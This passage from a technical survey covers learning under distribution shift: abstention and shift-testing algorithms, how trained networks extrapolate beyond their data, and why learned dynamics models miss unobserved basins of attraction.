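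A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training samples whose inputs are more frequent under the new distribution. Ben-David and colleagues showed that two tasks can have identical available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result for one and makes it much worse for the other. Reweighting also cannot compensate for a region with no samples, because it only changes the weights of existing samples.

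Even when learning is possible, connecting the two distributions may take a great deal of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the total number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases, even under strong assumptions and with a small hypothesis class. For example, if a thousand old and a thousand new inputs are drawn from the same trillion equally likely points, the chance that they share even one point is about one in a million, so it is hard to tell from samples of this size whether the distributions overlap. They also describe settings in which most of the samples can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, and the number of labelled samples required then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

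### Learning with abstention

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained guarantees for any new distribution by allowing the learner to abstain. The learner receives n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled new inputs. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on the rest. The target function must belong to a known class of finite VC dimension k and stay the same for the training and new inputs.

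The guarantee limits errors on new inputs, not counting rejections as errors, and also limits rejections of inputs from the training distribution. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains why it limits rejections on the training distribution rather than on the new inputs. A learner could avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so the definition has to limit rejections. But no learner can be guaranteed to reject few of the new inputs, because they may all come from unobserved regions.

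Suppose the target is an interval on a line, with the label 1 inside it and 0 outside. If some training inputs have the label 1, each end of the interval must lie between the outermost of them and the next training input with the label 0. The learner avoids all errors by rejecting new inputs in these two gaps. If every training input has the label 0, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. The learner can then reject the new inputs in each gap that contains more than, say, five of them, and predict 0 for the rest. Since the interval fits into a single gap, this causes at most five errors. The rule requires access to the new inputs before prediction, because the learner must count how many fall in each gap.

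Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Fit a classifier h to the training data.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining new inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and repeat the search. Otherwise, stop.

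The true target is among the classifiers searched, because it agrees with h on all the training data. When the algorithm stops, h therefore differs from the target on at most a share ε of the new inputs that it still classifies. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so by uniform convergence, which requires a finite VC dimension, it rejects few further inputs from the training distribution.

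With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new inputs is at most 2ε and the rejection rate under the training distribution is at most ε, where

ε = √(8k ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For lines in the plane and δ = 0.05, these limits are 32% and 16% with 10,000 samples of each kind, and 3.7% and 1.9% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an error of order √(k/n) is unavoidable for some classes. When the distribution does not change, the error is of order k/n, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the limit tenfold can therefore take a hundred times as many samples, rather than ten times as many.

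The learner's rejection rate on new inputs is at most its rate under the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the training and new distributions. This distance is half the one in Ben-David and colleagues' first theorem. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the new inputs come from outside the training distribution's support, the total variation distance is 0.1, and with 10,000 samples the learner rejects at most 26% of the new inputs. If the two distributions' supports do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the learner may reject every new input.

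The guarantee is impractical for a large network. If the dynamics network with 125,601 weights had a VC dimension equal to its number of weights, the limit on errors would fall below 100% only with about 76 million samples of each kind. Rejectron also needs a method that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes. Ordinary network training can replace this method, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

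Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant that chooses what to reject without using labels. They trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mix of lower and upper case. The variant rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the letters it kept. They advise against abstaining where it would mostly affect groups of people missing from the training data, and recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

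Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improved the rate by charging a fixed cost α for each abstention, with an error costing 1. Their algorithm considers all the classifiers that fit the training data and chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst loss any of them could imply on the new inputs. The expected loss is at most

α × (total variation distance) + 2k log₂(3n)/n.

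With α = 0.1, a distance of 0.1, k = 3 and n = 10,000, this is 0.019. About half comes from abstaining and half from the finite sample.

A refined version of their bound distinguishes regions that are rarely sampled in training from regions that are never sampled. If no input is more than ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the abstention term can be dropped and the sampling term multiplied by ten, which makes it 0.089 in this example. More data will reduce that term. But if a tenth of the new inputs come from a region with no training probability, the bound includes an abstention term of at least 0.1α, however large the sample.

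### Testing the new inputs before predicting

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) had the learner make a single decision about the whole new distribution instead of abstaining on individual inputs. The learner examines labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, then either rejects the new distribution or returns a classifier with guaranteed low error on it. If the new distribution is the same as the training distribution, the learner must accept it with high probability.

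One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of the input coordinates, up to some degree. It rejects the new inputs if any of their moments differs too much from that of the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of that degree to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match to a high enough degree, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the new ones. The guarantee applies to classes whose members each fit tightly between an upper and a lower polynomial of low degree.

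Such a test can accept new inputs that have zero probability under the training distribution. For example, a distribution on the three points −√3, 0 and √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, has the same moments as a standard normal distribution up to degree five. Matching more moments takes more points, but any finite set of points still has probability zero under a normal distribution. The classifier's accuracy at these points comes from the restriction on the class, as with the thresholds on even and odd numbers.

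When no classifier in the class is perfect under both distributions, the error bound includes a multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues proved that an error of this order is unavoidable. Even after acceptance, predictions can therefore be poor if the class is wrong for the new region.

With unlimited computing time, a finite VC dimension is enough for this kind of learning, because the distance of Ben-David and colleagues can be estimated from a moderate number of samples. But the known ways to compute that distance take exponential time even for classifiers with flat boundaries. Klivans and colleagues found faster algorithms by assuming a particular training distribution, such as a standard normal one. For flat boundaries in d dimensions and an error of ε, comparing moments takes time of order d to the power of about 1/ε². A combined method reduces the exponent to order log(1/ε). It locates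 the boundary precisely and checks that few new inputs lie near it. If nearly all the training labels are the same, the boundary is too far away to locate, so the method uses moments to check that nearly all the new inputs have that label too.

Learning other classes still takes a long time. If the inputs with the label 1 form a convex set, ordinary learning takes time 2 to a power of order √d, up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on ε. Klivans and colleagues proved that learning with a test for distribution shift needs time 2 to a power of order d. For d = 100, these exponents are of order 10 and 100.

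*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives comparable algorithms that abstain on individual inputs. They efficiently learn classifiers with flat boundaries, and some other basic classes, in high dimensions, without assuming that a separate method can find the best classifier in the class.

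## Fitting experiments: what trained networks do between and beyond their samples

The training data do not determine the target function's values in an unobserved region, but a trained network still returns a prediction there. Researchers can study these predictions by training networks on simple functions whose values they know everywhere.

### Between the samples

With one input and one hidden layer, a ReLU network computes a chain of straight pieces with at most one bend per hidden unit. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with twelve hidden units and 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced samples. The four networks had 10, 10, 11 and 12 bends that changed the slope by more than 0.05, while the error fell from 0.399 with 5 samples to 0.052 with 150. The extra samples mainly improved the placement of the bends and hardly changed their number.

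The number of units sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. A chain of 13 equal pieces that meets the curve at every bend is up to 0.053 too high between bends. Shifting it down by half that amount reduces the largest error to 0.027, and no chain of 13 pieces does better. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained 24 networks of eight different widths and compared each one's largest error with the smallest possible for its number of pieces. The trained networks' errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times that minimum, so training did not find the best function in the class even for this simple target.

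Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, describe more generally how samples affect a prediction. They start from a theorem that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 about gradient descent with very small steps. With N samples and squared loss, training changes the prediction at an input x by

−(2/N) Σ ∫ (f(xₙ) − yₙ) K(x, xₙ) dt,

where the sum runs over the samples and the integral over training time. K(x, xₙ) measures how far the outputs at x and at xₙ depend on the same weights. It is the dot product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. Each error at a training sample therefore also corrects the prediction at x, in proportion to K.

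If K is zero for every sample, training leaves the prediction at x at its random initial value. K is usually nonzero, even far from the data, because many units that are active at the edge of the data stay active beyond it. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to random batches of samples and to common optimisers such as Adam. Their version requires smooth activation functions, so it does not strictly cover ReLU.

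### Straight lines beyond the data

Along any ray from the origin, a ReLU network's output has finitely many bends, so it eventually becomes a straight line, though this alone doesn't determine how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a rate for networks with one hidden layer in the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealised setting where the layer is infinitely wide, the initial weights are random, and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. At distance t from the origin, the slope along the ray differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t.

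The rate comes from the units that can still switch on or off. At distance t from the origin in direction v, the sum entering a unit with weights w and constant b is t(w·v) + b. This sum can change sign beyond distance t only if |w·v| is smaller than |b|/t. For randomly drawn weights, the share of units meeting this condition is roughly proportional to 1/t.

Xu and colleagues then tested ordinary networks with two or four layers, in more than 2,000 combinations of data set and training settings. For each network, they chose 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the training region and going out by ten times its radius. R² was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. A straight line fitted to x² over such a stretch has an R² of about 0.96, so most of the networks' predictions were clearly closer to linear than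 a quadratic target would be.

As the theorem suggests, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They extrapolated linear targets well across many training settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which is linear along every ray from the origin, though not linear overall.

A linear target still requires samples in the right directions. Xu and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, the network converges to a linear target everywhere if the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin. In d dimensions, 2d samples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Ordinary linear regression needs only d linearly independent samples because it can fit only linear functions.

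If the training data miss a direction, training can leave the predictions in that direction unchanged. Suppose a network has one input and no constants in its units, and is trained on the target y = x using only positive inputs. Units with a positive weight are active only at positive inputs, and units with a negative weight only at negative inputs. Training therefore never changes the units with negative weights, and the predictions at negative inputs stay at their initial values. In experiments with up to 32 inputs, the extrapolation error was much larger when some coordinates always had the same sign or never varied. Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations do harm in the same way. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the training data lack some combinations of features, such as a camel on grass.

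Extrapolation also depends on where the data lie relative to the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers training data very far from the origin and a test point close to it. In the same infinite-width theory, the prediction near the origin approaches a quadratic function, although its second derivative can be zero in some directions. The two results are compatible because shifting all the data changes what the network learns. Temperatures in kelvin, for instance, are far from zero unless someone subtracts their average before training.

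Continuing in a straight line is correct when the target is also straight beyond the data. According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the corner at zero extrapolates with almost no error. They point out that the network must be able to represent the target and that the data must reveal every corner. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it cannot learn all fifty from data that covers only three.

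### Other activation functions

Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² with three networks of 64 hidden units that differed only in their activation function. All three matched the curve closely between −3 and 3 but diverged from it a short way outside that range. A ReLU network that leaves the training range at x = 3 with the correct slope of 6 predicts 6x − 9 from there on, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6 and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30.

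A sigmoid unit levels off in both directions, so a network of sigmoid units must too. In this experiment, the target is 9 at both ends of the training range, but the network's output more than doubled beyond the data before levelling off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers, is flat on one side and nearly linear on the other. In the 64-unit GELU network, 34 units had a positive input weight and 30 had a negative one, so some units kept growing on each side and the network did not flatten on either. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000, and the result at −200 was similar. Of 15 GELU networks of various widths, 14 continued in a sloping line on both sides.

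Dakhmouche and Gorji proved that the output of any network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units converges exponentially to a constant on each side of the training data. Their proof bounds the distance from the constant by C·exp(−κ(x − b)), where b is the edge of the data and C and κ depend on the trained weights. If κ is small or C is large, the output can change a great deal beyond the edge before it settles, as in the sigmoid example, although they describe the convergence as happening at the border of the training domain.

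Adding together several sigmoid networks of different depths reduced the mean squared extrapolation error from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic. For a tanh curve, which levels off by itself and already suited the standard network well, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

Xu and colleagues likewise found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh curves if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones did not, because composing quadratics produces polynomials of higher degree.

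### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually uses the softmax function to convert its output scores into probabilities, which for two classes depend only on the difference between the scores. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by ten multiplies every score by ten. If the scores at some input are 2 and 1, the probability of the first class is 73%. At ten times that input, the scores are 20 and 10, and the probability is 99.995%. As Rocha and colleagues recount, Matthias Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that ReLU networks give arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, because their outermost linear pieces extend to infinity.

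In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' predictions moved closer to a single constant as the test inputs became less like the training inputs. They trained image and text networks on eight data sets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by how easily a small model could be trained to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The constant was often near the best prediction that one can make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which usually means low confidence.

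Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the signals inside the network. A trained network's weights respond mainly to the few directions that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the constants added at each layer come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal to zero near the output, the constants alone produced nearly the best constant prediction. One exception to the pattern was adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network.

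The two findings may differ because they involve different kinds of shift. Moving an input outwards along a ray keeps its pattern and eventually makes the features larger, which pushes the scores apart. Noise or a new drawing style changes the pattern while pixel values stay in their usual range, so the features match the learned weights less well and become smaller. This explanation is inferred from the two mechanisms. If it is right, distance from the training data does not by itself indicate whether a classifier will be overconfident.

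Rocha and colleagues instead emphasise the architecture, limiting their claim of divergence to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the features to a standard size. Predictions from these networks can grow without limit. A predicted probability can't exceed 1, but it can still approach 1, so overconfidence remains possible.

Falling back on a constant prediction is useful if the constant leads to a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming a class without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so a network that reverts to predicting this average abstains. In other settings the constant is wrong, and Rocha and colleagues warn that people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value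 than an obviously diverging one.

### A sine wave from raw and transformed inputs

Aguilar and colleagues tested how much the form of the input matters. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on noise-free values of sin(x) between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. One version received x, and the other received sin(x) and cos(x). Both had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Outside it, the error was 155.9% with the raw input and 0.3% with the transformed inputs. These figures are the average absolute error divided by the target's average absolute value, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%.

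The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and adding 2π to x gives the same point again. The training range covers the whole circle, so extrapolating in x only requires the network to interpolate on the circle. The task is also very easy, because one of the two inputs is already the right answer. The experiment shows how much the right inputs can help, but choosing them required knowing that the target was periodic and what its period was.

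When the training values came from the sine's degree-nine Taylor polynomial instead, the network with raw inputs had an error of 154.3% against the sine, almost the same as before. How it continued the curve depended on the network, not on which of the two functions had produced the data.

Aguilar and colleagues repeated the test with two pretrained models, leaving their weights unchanged. TabPFN predicts a column of a table from example rows, and TimesFM forecasts time series. Replacing x with its sine and cosine reduced TabPFN's error from 226.2% to 0.1%. TimesFM's error was 8.9% with the raw series alone and 1.0% when the sine and cosine were added.

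TimesFM's success with the raw series seems to come from an inductive bias towards periodic continuations. When its data came from the Taylor polynomial, it still continued the series as a sine. Its error was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial, which was the correct function in that case.

### When the right inputs are not enough

In a second experiment, the candidate functions were x² and 4^(x−1). They are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues trained on noisy values for x between 1 and 2 and tested for x between 2 and 10. The natural transformation for x² is to take logarithms of both the input and the output, because log(x²) = 2·log(x), which is linear in log(x). The table gives the errors outside the training range in both experiments.

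| Model | sin(x), raw | sin(x), sine and cosine | x², raw | x², logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% | 77.7% | 28.3% |
| Linear regression | not reported | 0.0% | not reported | 3.2% |

Taking logarithms hardly helped the network and did not help TabPFN at all. The logarithm compresses the test range, but the training inputs then run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the model still has to extrapolate. Linear regression succeeds because it can only extrapolate in a straight line, which is correct on this scale.

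On evenly spaced test points, a model that stayed at 4, the value of x² at the edge of the data, would have an error of about 90%, and one that followed the tangent to x² at that edge would have an error of about 52%. The network's error was 83% to 85%, so its predictions were, on average, closer to the constant than to the tangent.

Linear regression extrapolates very differently if one takes the logarithm of only the output, which suits the exponential. When trained this way on values of x², its error beyond the training range was 13.5% measured against the exponential and more than 9,999% against x². When regression used the logarithms of both input and output and was trained on data from the exponential, its error there was 5.6% measured against x². In each case, the model followed the law that suited the transformation, even though the data came from the other law. Inside the training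 range, the errors were only about 1% for the right transformation and 3% for the wrong one.

A function class can also be too simple for the transformed problem. The function sin(x)·cos(2x) equals (sin(3x) − sin(x))/2, but Aguilar and colleagues supplied only the sines and cosines of x and 2x as inputs. Linear regression cannot form sin(3x) from these and had an error of about 82% outside the training range. A network, which can combine its inputs nonlinearly, had an error of 2.5%.

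A suitable network with the right inputs can still generalise poorly if it has too few training samples. Aguilar and colleagues built periodic targets with up to twelve inputs, supplied the exact sine and cosine of each input, and shifted the test inputs by a whole period. For a target that combined all four of its inputs, R² was −0.78 with 81 samples, 0.66 with 256 and 0.99 with 625. (A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.) With six inputs, R² was 0.70 with 4,096 samples and 0.99 with 15,625. In every case R² was almost the same on test inputs from the original period, so the sine and cosine inputs had removed the extrapolation problem and the remaining error came from a shortage of samples. The number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

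A slightly wrong transformation can fit the training range well but be much less accurate outside it. For a target with two inputs, a frequency 10% too low gave a typical error of 0.004 inside the range, half that of the exact frequency. Outside the range, the error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 for raw inputs. For a target with four inputs, transforming only one, two or three of them was worse than transforming none, with errors outside the range between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for raw inputs.

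This makes it risky to choose a transformation by its accuracy on held-out samples from the training range. In 300 trials with data from a sine, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation, which scores candidates in this way, to choose among four sets of inputs for linear regression. They ended up with the sine and cosine in 81% of trials and powers of x in the rest. When they instead scored the candidates on samples from a narrow strip just outside the training range, the sine and cosine scored best in every trial.

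### Comparisons between architectures

Designers can also build the helpful structure into the architecture. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with shortest paths through a road network. To update a junction's distance from the start, the Bellman–Ford algorithm adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and takes the smallest sum. It repeats this for every junction. A graph neural network has the same form if it applies a learned function to each of a node's neighbours and takes the minimum of the results. The learned function then only has to add two numbers, which is linear. The more common architecture sums the neighbours' contributions, so its learned parts would have to reproduce the minimum, which is not linear.

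Both versions did well on graphs like those in training. On graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths, the version with the minimum was much more accurate, but its errors were larger when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

Aguilar and colleagues compared a transformer with two state-space models, Mamba and S4D, which process a sequence by carrying a running summary from step to step. The task was to label each position in a sequence according to a random pattern that repeated after a fixed number of steps. They trained the networks on four repetitions and tested them on the next two. When each position was encoded as a sine and cosine with exactly the same period as the pattern, all three architectures had an average error of at most 0.2%. With the standard sinusoidal encoding or learned position vectors, they fitted the training positions perfectly but had errors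 of 96% or more on the new ones, compared with 99.6% for guessing.

Some of the networks could adjust the frequency of their position signal during training, so they could have represented the right period, but gradient descent did not reliably find it.

Architecture can make a large difference in other tasks. Delétang and colleagues, cited by Rocha and colleagues, trained 20,910 models and found that they could predict from the type of architecture whether a model would generalise out of distribution. For the architectures that failed, even large amounts of data and long training never produced useful generalisation, although the models had enough capacity to fit the training data.

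### Image generators asked for unseen values

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, ran a similar test on diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. They trained small models from scratch on simple 64-by-64-pixel drawings. Each model received a number that specified one property of the drawing, such as the radius of a circle. The unobserved region is a range of requested values. The table gives the share of images that met the request, averaged over several training runs.

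| Property | Training range | Trained values | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 100% | not tested | 52.5% |

Results outside the training range depend on how far outside it the test goes. For size, every run succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27 onwards. For position, accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the training square to 11% at 5.8 pixels. Some of the failed images contained several circles instead of one. But the models did more than copy the nearest training value, since at almost every radius outside the range, their circles were closer to the requested size than the largest or smallest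 training circle would have been.

In the rotation experiment, a periodic input did not ensure accuracy at unseen angles. The models received the sine and cosine of the angle, as in the sin(x) experiment, but the training angles left out a quarter of the circle. The unseen angles did not coincide with any training input, so the data did not determine the models' outputs there. Of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, four drew the arrow accurately at every unseen angle, with an average error below 2°. Three had average errors of 8° to 15°, and the other three failed badly near 0°, the angle furthest from the training range.

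Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with about the same number of training steps, changed accuracy outside the range by no more than the variation between runs. The added images all showed values from the same range. Larger models did not help consistently either, with higher average accuracy for position and count but lower for size and rotation.

How the model received the number had a stronger effect. For size, accuracy outside the range was 51.5% when a simple linear layer processed the radius, but only 7.1% and 9.9% with two standard encodings based on sines and cosines. Those encodings suit periodic quantities, and a radius is not periodic. Switching to a U-Net, an older convolutional design, raised accuracy on unseen counts from 52.5% to 79.6% but reduced it on unseen angles from 68.0% to 11.2%, no better than copying the nearest training angle.

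Sethi and colleagues also trained models on combinations of properties, such as colour and shape, and withheld some combinations. Models that saw many combinations with few images of each did better on the withheld ones than models that saw few combinations with many images of each.

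## Experiments with learned models of physical systems

In the fitting experiments, the researchers could choose where to sample. A recording of a physical system contains only the states the system passed through, and many systems never visit large parts of their state space on their own. Göring and colleagues studied what dynamics models learn about those unvisited parts, using systems that evolve without a controller.

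### A ball between two valleys

Their main example is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. Its state is the ball's position x and velocity y, which change at the rates

dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10.

The ball can rest at the top of the hill, at x = 0, or at the bottom of either valley, at x = ±√10 (about ±3.16). It stays at the top only if it is perfectly balanced, so almost every trajectory ends at the bottom of a valley. Each valley bottom is an attractor, meaning that nearby trajectories converge to it. In other systems, an attractor can be a closed loop, such as a steady oscillation, or a chaotic set on which the motion never repeats. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. A system with more than one attractor is multistable.

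A trajectory never crosses from one basin into another, so recordings of balls that settle in the right-hand valley contain no samples from the left-hand basin, no matter how many recordings there are or how long they run. The left-hand basin is outside the support of such data, but it can still be close to the samples, because at high speeds the two basins wind around each other in alternating bands.

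Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data and found only three with multistable examples. If a system has a single attractor, one long trajectory shows the long-run behaviour from every starting state, so success on such systems is in-distribution generalisation.

### What data from one basin leave open

The usual squared error is a poor measure of a model's long-run behaviour because, in a chaotic system, even a perfect model soon departs from the true trajectory if its starting state is slightly off. Göring and colleagues used two other measures. The statistical error compares how much time the true and modelled trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends up with the wrong kind of long-run behaviour, or in the wrong place. If a model lacks one of the attractors,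 both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin.

They proved that, for a multistable system, infinitely many smooth laws of motion have zero error on the observed basins and an error above some fixed amount on the others. The theorem excludes the special case in which trajectories in the unobserved part wander through all of it. For the Duffing oscillator, one can construct such laws by adding a smooth force that acts only inside the left-hand basin and moves its resting point from −3.16 to, for example, −2.5. Every trajectory in the right-hand basin stays the same. This applies the earlier two-function argument to long-run behaviour, and it holds for any loss function.

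The theorem does not exclude the possibility that training happens to find one of the correct laws. To see whether it does, Göring and colleagues trained three common types of model on four trajectories from one basin:

- A reservoir computer, which is a recurrent network with 500 units and fixed random connections. Training fits only the 1,000 output weights.
- A neural ODE, in which a network with 1,842 weights outputs the rate of change of the state and a numerical solver adds up the changes.
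- A recurrent network with 100 ReLU units and 1,116 weights, which outputs the next state directly.

They trained each type 50 times and tested it from a grid of 100 starting states covering both basins. The models reproduced the training trajectories, but all three types failed to generalise to the unobserved basin. The same happened in a system with two chaotic attractors, where the neural ODEs' predictions also diverged for many starting states.

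Two controls rule out insufficient network capacity and small sample size as causes of the poor generalisation. When trained on data from both basins, the same architectures learned the whole Duffing system, with statistical errors between 0.0014 and 0.0027. Göring and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the recurrent network. The error fell quickly as the data set grew when the data came from both basins, but stayed high however much they added when the data came from only one.

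### Why training does not find the second attractor

The network's initial weights are part of the explanation. Göring and colleagues drew random weights for their recurrent network, ran it untrained from many starting states and recorded where the trajectories ended. With the usual small initial weights, every network had a single resting point. Larger initial weights sometimes produced several attractors or oscillations, but gradient descent could then hardly train the networks. Trainable networks therefore start with a bias towards a single attractor, and fitting data from one basin does not require them to add another.

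Starting from a network that already reproduces both basins does not solve the problem. Göring and colleagues retrained 20 such recurrent networks, 20 times each, on data from one basin. The error on the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error on the basin in the data hardly changed. They found the same effect in a larger chaotic model of atmospheric convection.

They examined the curvature of the training loss around a good solution to find out why training moved away from it. The solution was a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions of weight space and downwards in others. The table gives the average number of directions of each kind for five of the networks.

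| Training loss computed on | Curves upwards | Flat | Curves downwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both basins | 172 | 182 | 150 |
| One basin | 103 | 311 | 90 |

Removing the data from one basin leaves about 130 more flat directions, in which the weights can change without raising the training loss. In the earlier pendulum example, an extra ReLU unit that was inactive on all the data kept its initial weight. A recurrent network, however, uses many of the same weights in both basins, so an update that slightly improves the fit in one can spoil the fit in the other.

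Göring and colleagues also compared networks trained on one basin with networks trained on both, using the loss on a trajectory that both sets had seen. The networks that reproduced the whole system lay in narrower valleys of this loss. Gradient descent is more likely to end up in a wide valley, so it is less likely to find these networks. In image classification, by contrast, wide valleys usually go with better generalisation.

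However, *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) reports that reservoir computers trained on trajectories from a single basin recovered the dynamics in other basins, including some with fractal-like boundaries. This result is compatible with the theorem but conflicts with treating the failures in Göring and colleagues' experiments as general. Their reservoir computers were trained on only four trajectories, and their test with increasing amounts of data used the recurrent network. Reservoir computers may have a more suitable inductive bias for some systems, but the training data can't be used to tell whether a given system is one of them.

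### Finding the equation instead

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) generalised to the second basin from the same kind of data. The user supplies a library of candidate terms. For two variables and powers up to three, these are 1, x, y, x², xy, y², x³, x²y, xy² and y³. SINDy estimates the rates of change from the recorded trajectory and writes them as a weighted sum of the terms, using a regression that sets most of the weights to zero. If it finds the weights 1, −1/2 and −1/10 for the terms x, y and x³ in the second Duffing equation, those weights give the force in both valleys.

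Göring and colleagues proved that a single trajectory from one basin is enough to identify the equations under two conditions. The library must contain the right terms, and no weighted sum of its terms may be zero along the entire trajectory. A trajectory on the circle x² + y² = 1 violates the second condition. Adding a multiple of x² + y² − 1, or of its product with x or y, to the equations changes the motion elsewhere but not on the circle. Every trajectory of an ideal spring without friction traces such a curve, so no single trajectory is enough for that system. One can check a recording by computing whether any weighted sum of the library's terms is zero at every sample.

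The condition on the library is harder to meet in practice. Suppose the library lacks the cubic term. Near the right-hand resting point, with u = x − √10, the force x − x³/10 equals −2u − 0.95u² − 0.1u³. A quadratic model can match the first two terms and will be accurate for small swings. But its force is also zero at x = 1.05, and to the left of that point it always pushes the ball further left. At x = −3.16, where the true force is zero, the model gives about −25, so it has no left-hand valley.

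A very large library does not solve the problem, because many combinations of its terms then fit the data. Göring and colleagues note that SINDy fails on many measurements of complex systems, such as the brain, for which nobody knows the right terms. SINDy succeeds on the Duffing oscillator because its library already contains the right terms.

Less specific knowledge, such as a symmetry, can also be enough. The Duffing equations stay the same if one reverses the signs of both x and y, so each basin is the mirror image of the other. A network constrained to have this symmetry would be as accurate on the left as on the right, even if all its data came from the right. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin showed a similar effect with a model of two interacting proteins whose equations stay the same if the proteins swap places. A graph network with the symmetry built in was accurate well beyond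 its training data, whereas a plain network learned the rates of change only near the data.

Their graph network also had separate parts for a node's own behaviour and for the influence of its immediate neighbours, and it could multiply the states of two neighbours. It generalised better than five standard graph networks without this combination of features. The form of the interaction therefore mattered, as well as which nodes were connected.

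### Models trained on many systems

Since 2025, researchers have also built foundation models for dynamical systems, which are trained on a wide range of systems and then applied to new ones without further training. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) introduced *DynaMix*, which receives a short recording of an unfamiliar system and continues it. DynaMix reproduced the shape of the system's attractor and its long-term statistics, while Chronos, a general foundation model for time series, did not.

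The test uses a new system rather than a new basin. The recording contains samples of the behaviour that the model has to continue. If it shows a ball settling in the right-hand valley, the correct continuation stays in that valley, so the model does not need to know about the left-hand one.

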